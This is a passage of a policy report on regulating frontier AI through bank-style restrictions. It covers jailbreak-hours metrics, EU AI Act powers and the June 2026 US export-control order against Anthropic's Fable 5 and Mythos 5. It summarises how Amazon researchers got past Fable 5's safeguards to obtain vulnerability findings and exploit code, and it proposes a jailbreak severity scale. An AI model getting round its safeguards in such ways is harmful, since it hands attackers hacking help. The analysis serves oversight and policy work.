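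| Expert hours spent attacking the model | How hard people have looked | Buy many hours of easy tests |

For misuse by customers, the closest equivalent to a bank's capital ratio is the number of hours needed to find a jailbreak. A regulator could divide the measured hours by the number it requires. A developer with a ratio of 1 or more would face no restriction. Below 1, it could not add new users, and below 0.5, it would have to remove the dangerous capability.

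The measurement would be noisy, though. Suppose the requirement is 40 hours and five teams take 40 hours on average. If a team's chance of success is the same in every hour, the true average could be anywhere from about 20 to about 123 hours (a 95% range), so the model could belong near the bottom of the scale or far above the requirement. Testing with 20 teams would narrow the range to about 27 to 66 hours, at four times the cost. Since a regulator couldn't treat small differences as real, it would need fewer and wider categories than those used for banks.

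A bank's capital also reflects many kinds of trouble at once, and no AI measure does. A jailbreak score doesn't measure the risk of stolen weights or of agents breaking out of a test. Just as banks are classified by their worst capital ratio, a regulator could score misuse, agents' own actions and security separately, and let the worst score decide how severe the response is. But the restriction would have to match the weakness, since a freeze on users does nothing to fix an unsealed test environment. Two developers in the same category could therefore face different orders, which leaves more to the regulator's judgment than bank law does.

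### What the macro-prudential proposal borrows

Mehta's July 2026 proposal, which supplied the compute-at-risk formula, is the most detailed attempt to apply bank regulation to frontier AI. It is macro-prudential, meaning it addresses risks across the whole industry rather than in one firm. It would start as a voluntary pilot.

Besides compute at risk, it has two other measures. One is a score from 0 to 1 for how consistently a model refuses, follows its rules and restrains its use of tools when testers put it under pressure. The other adds up the hours experts spend attacking the model:

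*weighted hours = sum of (hours × independence × access)*

Independence and access are both at most 1. For access, Mehta suggests placeholder values of 1.0 for testers who can see inside the model, 0.7 for those who can fine-tune it, 0.4 for an API with raised limits and 0.2 for the ordinary public interface. Suppose a developer's own staff spend 2,000 hours with full access, and a regulator gives them 0.3 for independence. They contribute 600 to the total. Fully independent outsiders who spend 1,000 hours on the public interface contribute 200. If the developer gave the outsiders full access, they would contribute 1,000, and the total would double from 800 to 1,600 with no extra hours.

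This formula's main attraction is that it rewards a developer for opening its systems. But it measures effort, and Mehta accepts that a heavily tested model isn't always safer. A low figure means that little is known about the model, and the proposal would then place tighter controls on how the developer runs it, such as caps on the speed of deployment.

The model for all this is Basel III, the international agreement on bank capital that followed the 2008 crisis. Mehta translates six of its tools:

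- capital buffers that grow with risk become safety requirements that grow with a model's scores
- extra rules for the largest banks become extra rules for the most important developers
- buffers that rise during credit booms become controls that tighten when AI capabilities advance quickly
- standard public reports become reports on tests, computing power and incidents
- banks' "living wills", their plans for an orderly closure, become plans for shutting a model down
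- central banks' expert staff become a government unit that can check developers' claims

This list omits prompt corrective action and the limits on brokered deposits. The proposal has no escalating restrictions for a weakened developer, no freeze on customer growth and no receivership as a last step. Its caps on deployment speed come closest to a narrowing order, but they apply to internal models and depend on the model's scores.

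Mehta also disagrees with prompt corrective action's use of sharp thresholds, because firms arrange their affairs to stay just on the right side of a line. IndyMac's $18 million is an example. The proposal instead relies mostly on averages over recent weeks or quarters, though a bad result on a dangerous-capability test can tighten controls at once. The case for thresholds is that regulators often delay when they can wait for another quarter's average, as supervisors did in the 1980s. For that reason, a narrowing order against one failing developer probably needs a threshold, while gradual adjustment suits rules for the whole industry.

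One of the proposal's defences against manipulation would help with either design. Banks that calculate their own risk have an incentive to understate it, so the latest Basel rules set a floor at 72.5% of what a standard formula gives. If the standard formula gives a bank $100 billion in risk-weighted assets and the bank's own model gives $50 billion, the bank has to use $72.5 billion. An AI developer could likewise publish its own score next to one an outsider calculated from a standard table, and a wide gap would prompt an audit.

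### Rapid user growth and brokered funding

A limit on rapid user growth is the closest match to the limit on brokered deposits. Insured depositors don't check their bank's loans, and ordinary chatbot users don't check whether the chatbot would help someone else attack a hospital, because others would bear the harm. Either kind of company can also grow faster than its controls, as happened at N26, where BaFin capped customer numbers after the bank's systems fell behind.

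The deposit rule stops new money but leaves existing accounts alone. An adequately capitalized bank can apply for a waiver, but it must show that accepting the deposits would be safe. Under a similar rule, an AI developer whose safeguards had slipped slightly could keep its existing users, add no more, and apply to resume growth once outside testers were satisfied.

The growth freeze applies to a bank's total assets, regardless of how many customers it has. The AI equivalent would be a limit on total use, such as the amount of text a model processes for customers.

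Weak banks seek brokered deposits because they are weak, so a limit on these deposits mainly affects banks that are gambling. AI differs in an important way, because people don't choose a model for its poor safeguards, apart from a few who want fewer refusals. A fast-growing AI service is usually just popular, so its growth is much weaker evidence of a problem than a surge in brokered deposits would be. The regulator therefore has to establish the weakness first, by testing the model, and treat growth as what makes that weakness more harmful.

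The owners' incentives differ as well. A bank's capital measures both how close it is to failure and how much its owners still have to lose, so owners are most tempted to gamble when their bank is closest to failure. The owners of a rich AI developer still have a great deal to lose even if its safeguards are poor. The developer may take risks for other reasons, such as a race with a competitor, but limiting its users wouldn't remove those reasons.

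Brokered-deposit limits and a growth limit for AI share the problem of deciding which intermediaries to cover. The FDIC's definition of a deposit broker has a long list of exceptions, including property managers, title companies and advisers that place less than a quarter of their customers' assets in banks. Most of these are reasonable on their own, but together they give firms a reason to dispute where the boundary lies. A growth limit for AI would attract similar requests for exceptions from app makers, schools and cloud companies. Travis Hill, then the FDIC's vice chairman, made the opposite complaint about the 2024 proposal, that the term "brokered deposit" already covers many different kinds of deposits. His objection suggests defining the AI limit by what makes growth dangerous, so that an app that only summarises invoices needn't count the same as a reseller that passes on the whole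 model.

### Harm without an insurer, and the cost of lost revenue

Bank regulators can measure a restriction's effect in dollars on a single deposit insurance fund. Harm from AI is spread across victims such as a hospital that loses its records, a family that loses its savings or a company whose code an agent has corrupted, and no single body totals the losses. So no one has the FDIC's financial reason to act early, and it is hard to tell afterwards whether a restriction saved more than it cost. A legislature could copy banking's mandatory review by having an inspector examine the regulator's conduct after any AI incident above a stated size.

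AI oversight also has no equivalent of receivership, the last step in bank supervision. A receiver can sell a failed bank to a healthy one over a weekend, and insured customers often notice little more than a new name. Mehta points out that finance also has central banks that can lend in an emergency, while nothing comparable can undo the spread of a misbehaving AI system. Without a receiver, the last step for a model is a halt, which hurts customers instead of protecting them as the bank system does.

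Restrictions can also make the original problem worse. Debevoise's *FDIC Proposal Would Make Brokered Deposit Regulations More Opaque and Burdensome* (2024) quotes Hill as generally sceptical of sweeping rules that cut banks off from some kinds of funding as their condition deteriorates. A bank that can't replace maturing deposits may have to sell good assets at a loss, which reduces its capital further. Similarly, an AI developer that loses revenue because of restrictions has less money for safety work.

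Suppose a developer takes in $100 million a month. Running the model for customers costs $60 million and monitoring that use costs $10 million. Of the remaining $30 million, $15 million goes to safety research and $10 million to other fixed costs, leaving $5 million.

| | No restriction | Growth freeze | Use cut by half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $100 million | $100 million | $50 million |
| Running and monitoring the model | $70 million | $70 million | $35 million |
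| Left for safety research and other fixed costs | $30 million | $30 million | $15 million |
| Needed for them | $25 million | $25 million | $25 million |
| Surplus or shortfall | +$5 million | +$5 million | −$10 million |

The freeze takes away the developer's future growth but leaves its safety budget intact. The cut leaves the developer $10 million short every month, and it can postpone safety research more easily than it can postpone paying for electricity. A developer with wealthy investors could cover the gap, so the danger to safety research is greater for small companies, and greater for any company if the restriction lasts.

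Bank law reduces this danger by stopping dividends before it stops deposits, and by requiring a weak bank to get permission before it pays bonuses. An AI regulator could similarly forbid the developer, while the restriction lasts, to cut its safety staff or monitoring or to move computing power from safety work to training its next model.

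## Legal powers, and the June 2026 order against Anthropic

Bank supervisors know in advance which limits apply when a bank's capital falls below a set level. Officials who want to narrow access to an AI model have much less clearly defined powers. The European Commission can ask a company to restrict a model, and the US Commerce Department can require a licence to export one, but neither power has a fixed trigger. Congress also designed the US export power for goods and technology that cross a border.

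| Power | Who holds it | What it can restrict | Used to narrow access to a frontier model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 93 of the EU AI Act | European Commission | Availability in the EU, up to a recall | Apparently not by early December 2026 |
| Export-control letter | US Commerce Department | Exports, and releases to foreigners inside the US | Yes, against Anthropic on 12 June 2026 |
| Executive order of 2 June 2026 | Several US agencies | Nothing, because companies take part voluntarily | No, though the White House informally asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 |
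| State laws in California, New York and Illinois | State officials | Nothing directly | No |

### What the European Commission can ask for

The AI Act makes the Commission responsible for companies that provide general-purpose models, and the Commission acts through its AI Office. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes three powers that escalate in sequence. The AI Office can demand documents and information under Article 91, and it can evaluate a model under Article 92. The Commission can then ask the provider to act. The European Commission's *Article 93* lists what it may request:

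- steps to comply with the duties that apply to every provider, such as documenting the model
- measures to reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk to the whole EU
- a restriction on the model's availability, its withdrawal, or its recall

Every request must be necessary and appropriate, but only a request for risk-reducing measures explicitly depends on an evaluation. Read literally, this lets the Commission request a recall on less evidence than it needs to request a better filter. Doing so would be unwise, because a court would ask why the recall was proportionate.

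The Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems, not models. Withdrawal stops further supply, while recall also applies to products people already have. The difference hardly matters for a hosted model, because the developer can refuse any customer's next request. A developer can withdraw published weights but cannot recall them.

The power to restrict availability seems broad enough to cover most narrowing orders. The Commission could ask a provider to keep a model hosted, admit only approved users or release it in stages. It would find internal deployment harder to restrict, because a model that a company uses only for its own work may never be on the market.

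Before making a request, the AI Office may open a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider offers commitments that address the risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Article 94 gives providers the procedural rights in the EU's product-safety rules, including a statement of the grounds and at least ten working days to respond, unless the matter is urgent.

A provider that refuses a request under Article 93 may be fined. According to the European Commission's *Article 101*, the maximum is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. That is €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion, and €15 million for any company with a turnover below €500 million. The Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, and before imposing a fine it must send the provider its preliminary findings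 and hear the reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

If restricting a model would cost the €20 billion company €1 billion in European sales, paying a single €600 million fine would be cheaper. Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments, which could make continued refusal expensive, but it doesn't set a rate for them.

### How far the Commission has gone

These powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August. One set of requests covered security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models already on sale. The other went to more than 30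 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

The incidents involving OpenAI's agents brought Article 93 into public view. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, reports that when a journalist asked about them at the Commission's press briefing on 11 September, spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases and where necessary". Cornelißen notes that this was the first time the Commission had publicly raised a recall in connection with specific incidents.

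The Commission doesn't appear to have followed up with a request under Article 93. In early December, Mätzler was still treating the August requests as the start of enforcement. The office is new to this work. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* says its scientific panel of 60 independent experts had only recently held its first meeting.

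If the Commission restricts a model in the EU market, developers will at least be able to comply roughly, because the restriction would depend mostly on where the customer is. They already block some regions by location, though imperfectly.

### Export-control letters

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the rules on what companies may export. Much ordinary software needs no export licence, but BIS can require a single company to get one for a certain kind of transaction by sending it a confidential written notice called an "is informed" letter. The Harvard Law Review blog essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains how the department used such a letter against Anthropic.

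The rules also apply inside the US, where releasing controlled technology to a foreign person counts as a "deemed export" to that person's country. A foreign person is, broadly, anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. For example, an American firm that shows controlled designs to an Indian engineer on a work visa in Seattle is treated as exporting them to India.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick combined the two in his letter to Anthropic. News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), reposting a Bloomberg report, quotes the main clause, which required Anthropic "until further notice" to get an individually validated licence before sending either model abroad or transferring it to a foreign person, even one living in the US. A company can apply for such a licence for a few known buyers, but not for every member of the public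 who might open an app.

Lutnick relied on a rule about military intelligence. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. That is a reason to act, but Lutnick gave Anthropic no facts showing how likely this was. Harvard Law Review also points out that the rule covers only users from a defined set of countries. The letter had no such limit, so it also covered Canadians and Koreans.

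The government could answer that a military buyer would hide behind a front company in a friendly country. That would justify checks on buyers from such countries, but it is a weaker reason to bar a Canadian nurse using the model in Ohio.

### Whether using a hosted model is an export

When someone in Paris uses Fable, the weights stay on a server and only the answer crosses the border. If this kind of remote access isn't an export, BIS may have had no power to block it.

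Harvard Law Review argues that giving someone access to Fable probably isn't a deemed export. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology, and in 2016 BIS explained that potential access to technology is not a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology. BIS has also treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. Fable users never see the weights, the design or the source code, but Anthropic engineers who work directly with the weights probably do receive the technology.

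The government's best reply is that if a rival can copy much of a model by collecting its answers, a technique called distillation, access may amount to a slow transfer of the model itself. Harvard Law Review counters by comparing models to ordinary software. The deemed-export rule covers source code, which people can read, but excludes object code, the version that computers run, even though a skilled engineer can work back from object code to source code with much effort.

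The comparison is legally sound but describes the risk less well. Anthropic's figures for the summer suggest that rivals collected about 190 million exchanges, so distillation may be far more practical than taking software apart. But distillation depends on collecting many exchanges, and the letter applied equally to one question from a foreign student and a million from a rival laboratory.

Other lawyers were more sympathetic to the government's case. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) called the legal authority plausible and the facts murky. He also suggested that a single answer from a model might count as controlled technology if it contained information necessary to make some other controlled item. This would avoid the question of whether a release occurred, since the user plainly receives the answer. But Lutnick's letter controlled the models as a whole and named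 no such items.

Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* defends acting first and settling the technical merits later. If officials thought a jailbreak could give foreigners dangerous hacking abilities, a fast and sweeping suspension was the cautious choice. This argument is stronger when the harm would be harder to reverse, but acting before testing the evidence also makes a quick review more important.

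BIS had few better options. It could have put the models on its list of controlled items, but in May 2025 the Trump administration rescinded the Biden-era rule that created a category for model weights. The Treasury's sanctions already cover some cloud services for Russia, but the statute behind them exempts "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers.

No court settled these legal questions, so the next developer to receive such a letter will face the same uncertainty. Legion LegalTech, an American legal-technology company, sued on 23 June. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion asked a federal judge in Washington to vacate the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction. Legion dropped the case after access returned (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, 2026).

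### The executive order on early access

Ten days before the letter, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which leaves release decisions to the companies. It gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to set up a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

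Developers may then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to other trusted partners. They may also work with the government to select those partners. The 30 days come before the first limited release, so general release could be considerably later. If a company used all 30 days and then ran a preview as long as the 13-day one for GPT-5.6, the public would get the model 43 days after the government did.

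The order also bars reading this part as authorizing mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. That limit applies only to the section it appears in, so agencies keep their powers under other laws, including the export rules, and Lutnick's letter did not contradict the order's text. But the letter did make the voluntary offer look different to any company considering refusing it.

### State laws

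California's SB 53 sets rules for reporting incidents and requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but the law doesn't let officials limit who may use a model. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties, with penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. The legislature first passed a version that would have banned releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments removed the ban. Illinois appears to have taken the same approach, requiring disclosure and penalizing violations.

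A state attorney general could still ask a court for an injunction under general consumer-protection law, for example against a chatbot that harms children, and the court would decide the terms. The federal government is trying to override state AI laws. Lathrop GPM's *New Executive Order Signals Evolving Federal Approach to AI* describes the June order as building on a December 2025 order about federal pre-emption.

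State officials can therefore punish a developer for hiding an incident, but they can't freeze its sign-ups in response. In the US, only the federal export rules have so far produced a binding restriction on access to a frontier model.

### Nineteen days in June

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, to a small number of Project Glasswing partners |
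| 12 June | Lutnick's letter arrives at 5:21 p.m., and Anthropic switches both models off for everyone |
| 26 June | The Commerce Department lets Anthropic reopen Mythos 5 to more than 100 US institutions |
| 30 June | The department lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access to Fable 5 worldwide |

Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) quotes an official who said the administration had unsuccessfully asked Anthropic to pause the release, and that this prompted the letter. Violations would bring financial and civil penalties.

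Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes an order that barred access by all foreign nationals, inside or outside the US, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's other models stayed available. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the order the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model.

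### The evidence behind the order

The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon invests in Anthropic and sells its models, so it had little reason to exaggerate the problem. According to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to the administration.

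Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. It found that many weaker models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All of the models it tested (at least eight) could also write the exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much less capable model.

The result suggests that the marginal harm of what Amazon found was close to zero. Kimi K2.7 comes from a Chinese company, so a Chinese military user would not have needed Fable for this work. But Anthropic ran the comparison itself and chose the models. It also tested only what Amazon's researchers got out of Fable, and someone who kept trying might use the bypass to get further. Anthropic responds that the technique reached only routine defensive work, which its filters block as a precaution, and exposed none of the hacking skills that set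 Mythos apart.

Anthropic's account also changed during the dispute. On 12 June it described a few minor, already known vulnerabilities and said the government had given it only verbal evidence. On 30 June, after reviewing the report with Amazon and the government, it added the exploit code to its account. The later account is somewhat more serious, which is a reason to have an outsider examine such a finding before either side interprets it publicly.

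CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, examined the safeguards. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the improved versions and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, weak safeguards on Fable can't fully explain the order.

Part of the concern may have been about who had access to Mythos. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the US worried about partners with close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. This concern would fit the military-intelligence rule better than Amazon's finding does. But it involves one customer of Mythos 5, which a regulator could have asked Anthropic to remove.

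### How the restrictions came off

The letter set no condition for lifting the restrictions, and officials gave different accounts of what would end them. The official who spoke to Axios on 12 June said that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. Anthropic could do nothing to speed that up. Fortune (2026) reported that officials told the company they would lift the restrictions once it had resolved their security concerns.

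Anthropic was under pressure to settle. It had filed confidentially for a stock-market listing weeks earlier, and its latest valuation was above $900 billion. Co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick and other senior officials, while chief executive Dario Amodei kept a low profile to reduce friction.

On 26 June, Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to the organisations listed in an annex, to their foreign employees or to its own foreign employees. Those organisations could not count on keeping their access, because Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time" and to adjust the licence requirements if circumstances changed (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026).

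Mythos, which has fewer safeguards, therefore came back before Fable. Anthropic could do this because it already knew each Mythos customer, whereas Fable was open to the public. Fable returned after Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocks Amazon's technique. Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* quotes Lutnick as saying that the department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. The word "approve" is surprising because the administration had ruled out preclearance four weeks earlier.

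Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, together with their safeguards and staff to help with testing. It will report significant jailbreaks quickly and share the fixes so that officials can test them. It offered computing power and dedicated teams for joint research, and said it would work towards a voluntary standard for the whole industry.

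These promises resemble the commitments that a provider can offer under Article 93. In the EU, the Commission would make them binding by a formal decision and close the case. Anthropic's promises are voluntary, and nobody published a decision explaining which of them persuaded the government. Axios found it unclear how Anthropic had addressed the concerns. The government can still enforce the promises informally by sending another letter.

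### A scale for judging jailbreaks

Anthropic argued that the episode happened partly because developers and governments have no shared way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. It proposed a severity scale, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can already do the same | It speeds up even experts significantly |
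| Breadth | It works for one narrow target | It works for many kinds of attack |
| Ease of turning it into an attack | It needs much skilled work and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | Anyone can find it online |

On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique scores low on capability gain, because weaker models could do the same work. It may score higher on ease of use, since Anthropic described it as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. A regulator using the scale would have to weigh these two criteria against each other. Capability gain should probably come first, because a jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools does little harm even if it spreads easily.

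A scale like this would also help officials explain their decisions. A letter that included a score and the test behind it would give the developer something specific to dispute. But the companies drafting the scale sell the models, so they have an interest in one that makes most jailbreaks look minor.

### The argument over the process

Anthropic supported a government role in release decisions. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* recounts that two days before the letter, Amodei had called for mandatory tests by a qualified third party, covering hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. In its statement, the company said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It objected that this order met none of those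 standards, and that recalling models over one narrow jailbreak would halt nearly every new release if applied across the industry.

They don't seem to have done so. In July the administration approved GPT-5.6 after its limited preview, although AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every round of its tests. AISI had inside help, but a universal jailbreak is still a more serious finding than the one in Amazon's report.

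Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, defended the letter at a House hearing in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that he would not confirm whether Jassy had raised concerns with the White House. He said the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risk of spreading the model. Asked whether BIS had done that analysis, he pointed to CAISI.

Kessler also confirmed that no other agency had reviewed the letter, and said the rules didn't require it. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications, but BIS doesn't necessarily consult them before sending an "is informed" letter. This lets BIS act quickly when the danger is real, but it also lets BIS restrict a product used around the world with fewer checks than it applies to a single shipment.

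Members of both parties raised concerns. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected to making major policy through private letters to individual companies instead of rules that apply to all. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the agency's policies before funding more enforcement. When Ami Bera, a Democrat, asked how the government could get the next developer to come forward voluntarily, Kessler replied that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread.

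Kessler's answer makes the order on early access less voluntary than its wording suggests. A developer that declines to share a model breaks no rule, but it knows which office can restrict the model afterwards. This pressure may well get officials earlier access, which is useful. But a company could receive a letter because it refused, and outsiders could not tell that letter from one based on danger.

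Members of Congress had trouble learning what had happened. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), sent six days after the order, based its description of the order on public accounts and conversations with experts. It raised questions about the order's effect on American competitiveness and on other developers.

Outside critics mostly objected to the choice of tool. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, noted that both the US and the UK had reviewed Fable 5 before its launch, and that the government was already in litigation with Anthropic over a separate dispute. R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* argued that all software has flaws that need repair, so a government that reacts this way to each one has a kill switch for American AI companies. Reddie made a similar point about safeguards, arguing that nobody can build a useful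 model that is impossible to misuse.

Anthropic had no chance to answer the evidence before the order took effect. That is a better objection than the criticism about the earlier review, because a model can pass a review in May and still have a weakness that someone finds in June. A regulator who ignored new evidence because of an old test would be failing at the job.

### A line that Anthropic could not draw

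The letter's terms did not restrict most Americans' access, but Anthropic shut them out too because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. A chatbot account typically includes an email address and a rough location, neither of which shows the owner's citizenship. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, since the order also covered foreigners inside the US.

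Anthropic said the model was deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Even at a million identity checks a day, checking 200 million users would have taken more than six months.

Business customers were no easier to screen. If an American company has 100 employees using the model, and each has an independent 5% chance of being a foreign person, the chance that it has none is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. Nearly every such customer would therefore have had to identify which of its employees were foreign persons, and Anthropic would have had to depend on each company to enforce the ban. Greenberg Traurig warned that the problem extended to software that calls the model on a user's behalf, including automated agents and tools that switch to the newest model without anyone choosing it.

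The penalties also pushed Anthropic toward excluding too many people, as they would any developer in its position. It risked punishment for every foreign user it let in, but none for shutting out Americans.

Reddie remarks in passing that shutting down access to a model may also serve a political purpose. Anthropic might have kept Mythos 5 running for a few American partners that could vouch for their staff. But it received the letter on a Friday evening, and its Mythos customers, the only group it could have identified fairly quickly, were far fewer than the members of the public who used Fable.

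The letter of 26 June worked better because Lutnick exempted about 100 named organisations, including their foreign employees. Anthropic had to recognise the organisations, but nobody had to check individuals' nationality. A rule admitting only a short list was much stricter on paper than a ban on foreigners, yet more Americans had access to Mythos 5 under it than the day before.

| Possible line in June | Could Anthropic check it at once? | Who would have lost access |
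|---|---|---|
| All foreign persons | No | Everyone, as happened |
| Users connecting from certain countries | Roughly, by internet address | People in those countries, and few determined spies |
| Everyone outside a list of organisations | Yes | The public, for both models |
| One type of request, such as finding software flaws | Mostly, with classifiers | Programmers whose harmless requests the filter blocked |

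Restricting the type of request would have matched Amazon's finding most closely, and Anthropic and the government ended up with roughly that restriction. It would have needed the improved classifier, which took up to two and a half weeks. In the meantime, the government could have asked Anthropic to send all security-related requests to an older model and keep Fable running for everything else. That would have annoyed many programmers, but hospitals, schools and offices would have kept the model.

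Officials may have understood that their order would shut the models down completely, since one said the model needed to remain locked down. If so, they should have ordered a halt and defended it as one. Banning only foreigners let the government describe its action as a limit on exports, but an American company like Legion also lost the model and had to sue over an order whose terms did not restrict it.

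## Drafting the order and checking that it is obeyed

The June letter relied on separating users by nationality, which Anthropic could not do because it didn't know their nationalities. A regulator can avoid this and several other mistakes by settling a few points before it sends an order.

### What the order has to settle

The order should start by describing the failing and the harm that could follow from it, in enough detail for the developer to dispute them. For example, it could say "For seven weeks nobody reviewed the requests that the filter flagged, and criminals used the gap to plan frauds" rather than "inadequate safeguards". The developer then knows what to fix, and a judge can ask whether each restriction would make such frauds harder.

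If the regulator lists only product names, the developer can sell the same model under a new name. If it writes "all models", the order also covers a harmless transcription tool. The order avoids both problems if it names the current versions and covers any later model that scores at least as high on a stated test.

The regulator also has to list every route to those models. These include the app, the API, cloud marketplaces, resellers and the developer's own staff. Greenberg Traurig, advising companies on the June order, added models built into a company's internal tools, and use by contractors and affiliates. Cloud marketplaces pose a problem because the cloud company keeps the customer records. The order could require the developer to stop supplying any marketplace that hasn't confirmed in writing that it applies the same limit.

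The developer must be able to tell what each clause covers from data it already holds. A regulator can test a draft clause by asking the developer how many accounts it would affect, because a developer that can't answer within a day can't apply the clause within a day.

The lead time depends on whether the developer already has the controls the order requires. Turning off a feature may take hours, while building identity checks may take weeks. The regulator can often avoid the wait by wording the clause so that the developer can comply by offering less. "No new accounts without an identity check" can start at once, because a developer without such checks can close its sign-up page and reopen it when the checks are ready.

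Drills would show how much notice a developer really needs. In November 2026, experts convened by California's governor, Gavin Newsom, recommended that developers of large systems prove they can shut a model down in an emergency, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. A regulator could ask for the same proof for single features, such as by having a developer switch off browsing for an hour on a night with little traffic.

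The order should state what users can fall back on, such as an older model, and who must keep their access. Otherwise the developer may shut out too many people for fear of penalties, as in June.

Incident reports need a deadline in hours so that a regulator can tell whether a company has missed it. The White House's Super Intelligence Force asked companies in October to disclose incidents "immediately", according to *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026), a digest by the law firm Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin. That word sets no definite time. The California experts would cut the state's general deadline for critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours.

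Finally, the order needs a test that the developer can pass to end it early and a date on which it expires regardless. The official reasons for ending the June restrictions would make poor tests. Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, Fortune (2026) reported. In a letter that the Financial Times described, he credited the company's agreement to detect and address security risks, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). A developer can't measure its alignment with a country's interests, so it can't know when it has met that test.

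### Two banks that broke limits they had agreed to

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has used a similar restriction on two app-based banks, Starling and Monzo. Both had grown faster than their defences against money laundering. In each case, the FCA asked the bank to apply for a restriction on its licence, and the bank agreed not to open new accounts for high-risk customers while it fixed its controls. The restrictions used about 20 detailed categories to define high risk.

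The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) on Starling and the FCA's *Final Notice* (2025) on Monzo record how badly this went.

| | Starling | Monzo |
|---|---|---|
| Restriction began | 17 September 2021 | 5 August 2020 |
| Restriction ended | Still in force in September 2024 | 26 February 2025 |
| Accounts opened in breach | 54,359, for 49,183 high-risk customers | 33,039, of which 26,325 were for high-risk customers |
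| Period that the count covers | September 2021 to September 2024 | August 2020 to June 2022 |
| Fine, which also covers other failings | £28.96 million | £21.09 million |

Monzo opened the other 6,714 accounts without taking or documenting the extra steps the restriction required. The bank estimated that it had taken on 34,262 high-risk customers because it skipped some of its new checks or ran them on incorrect information. Some of these cases overlap with the breaches in the table, so the figures can't be added.

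Starling's main problem was that the people who had to carry out the restriction didn't know about it. Consultants found that nobody had told the engineers who had to change the bank's systems. Senior managers disagreed about who was responsible, and internal audit didn't learn of the restriction until late 2022. Some reports to managers covered how to reduce or remove the restriction instead of whether the bank was obeying it.

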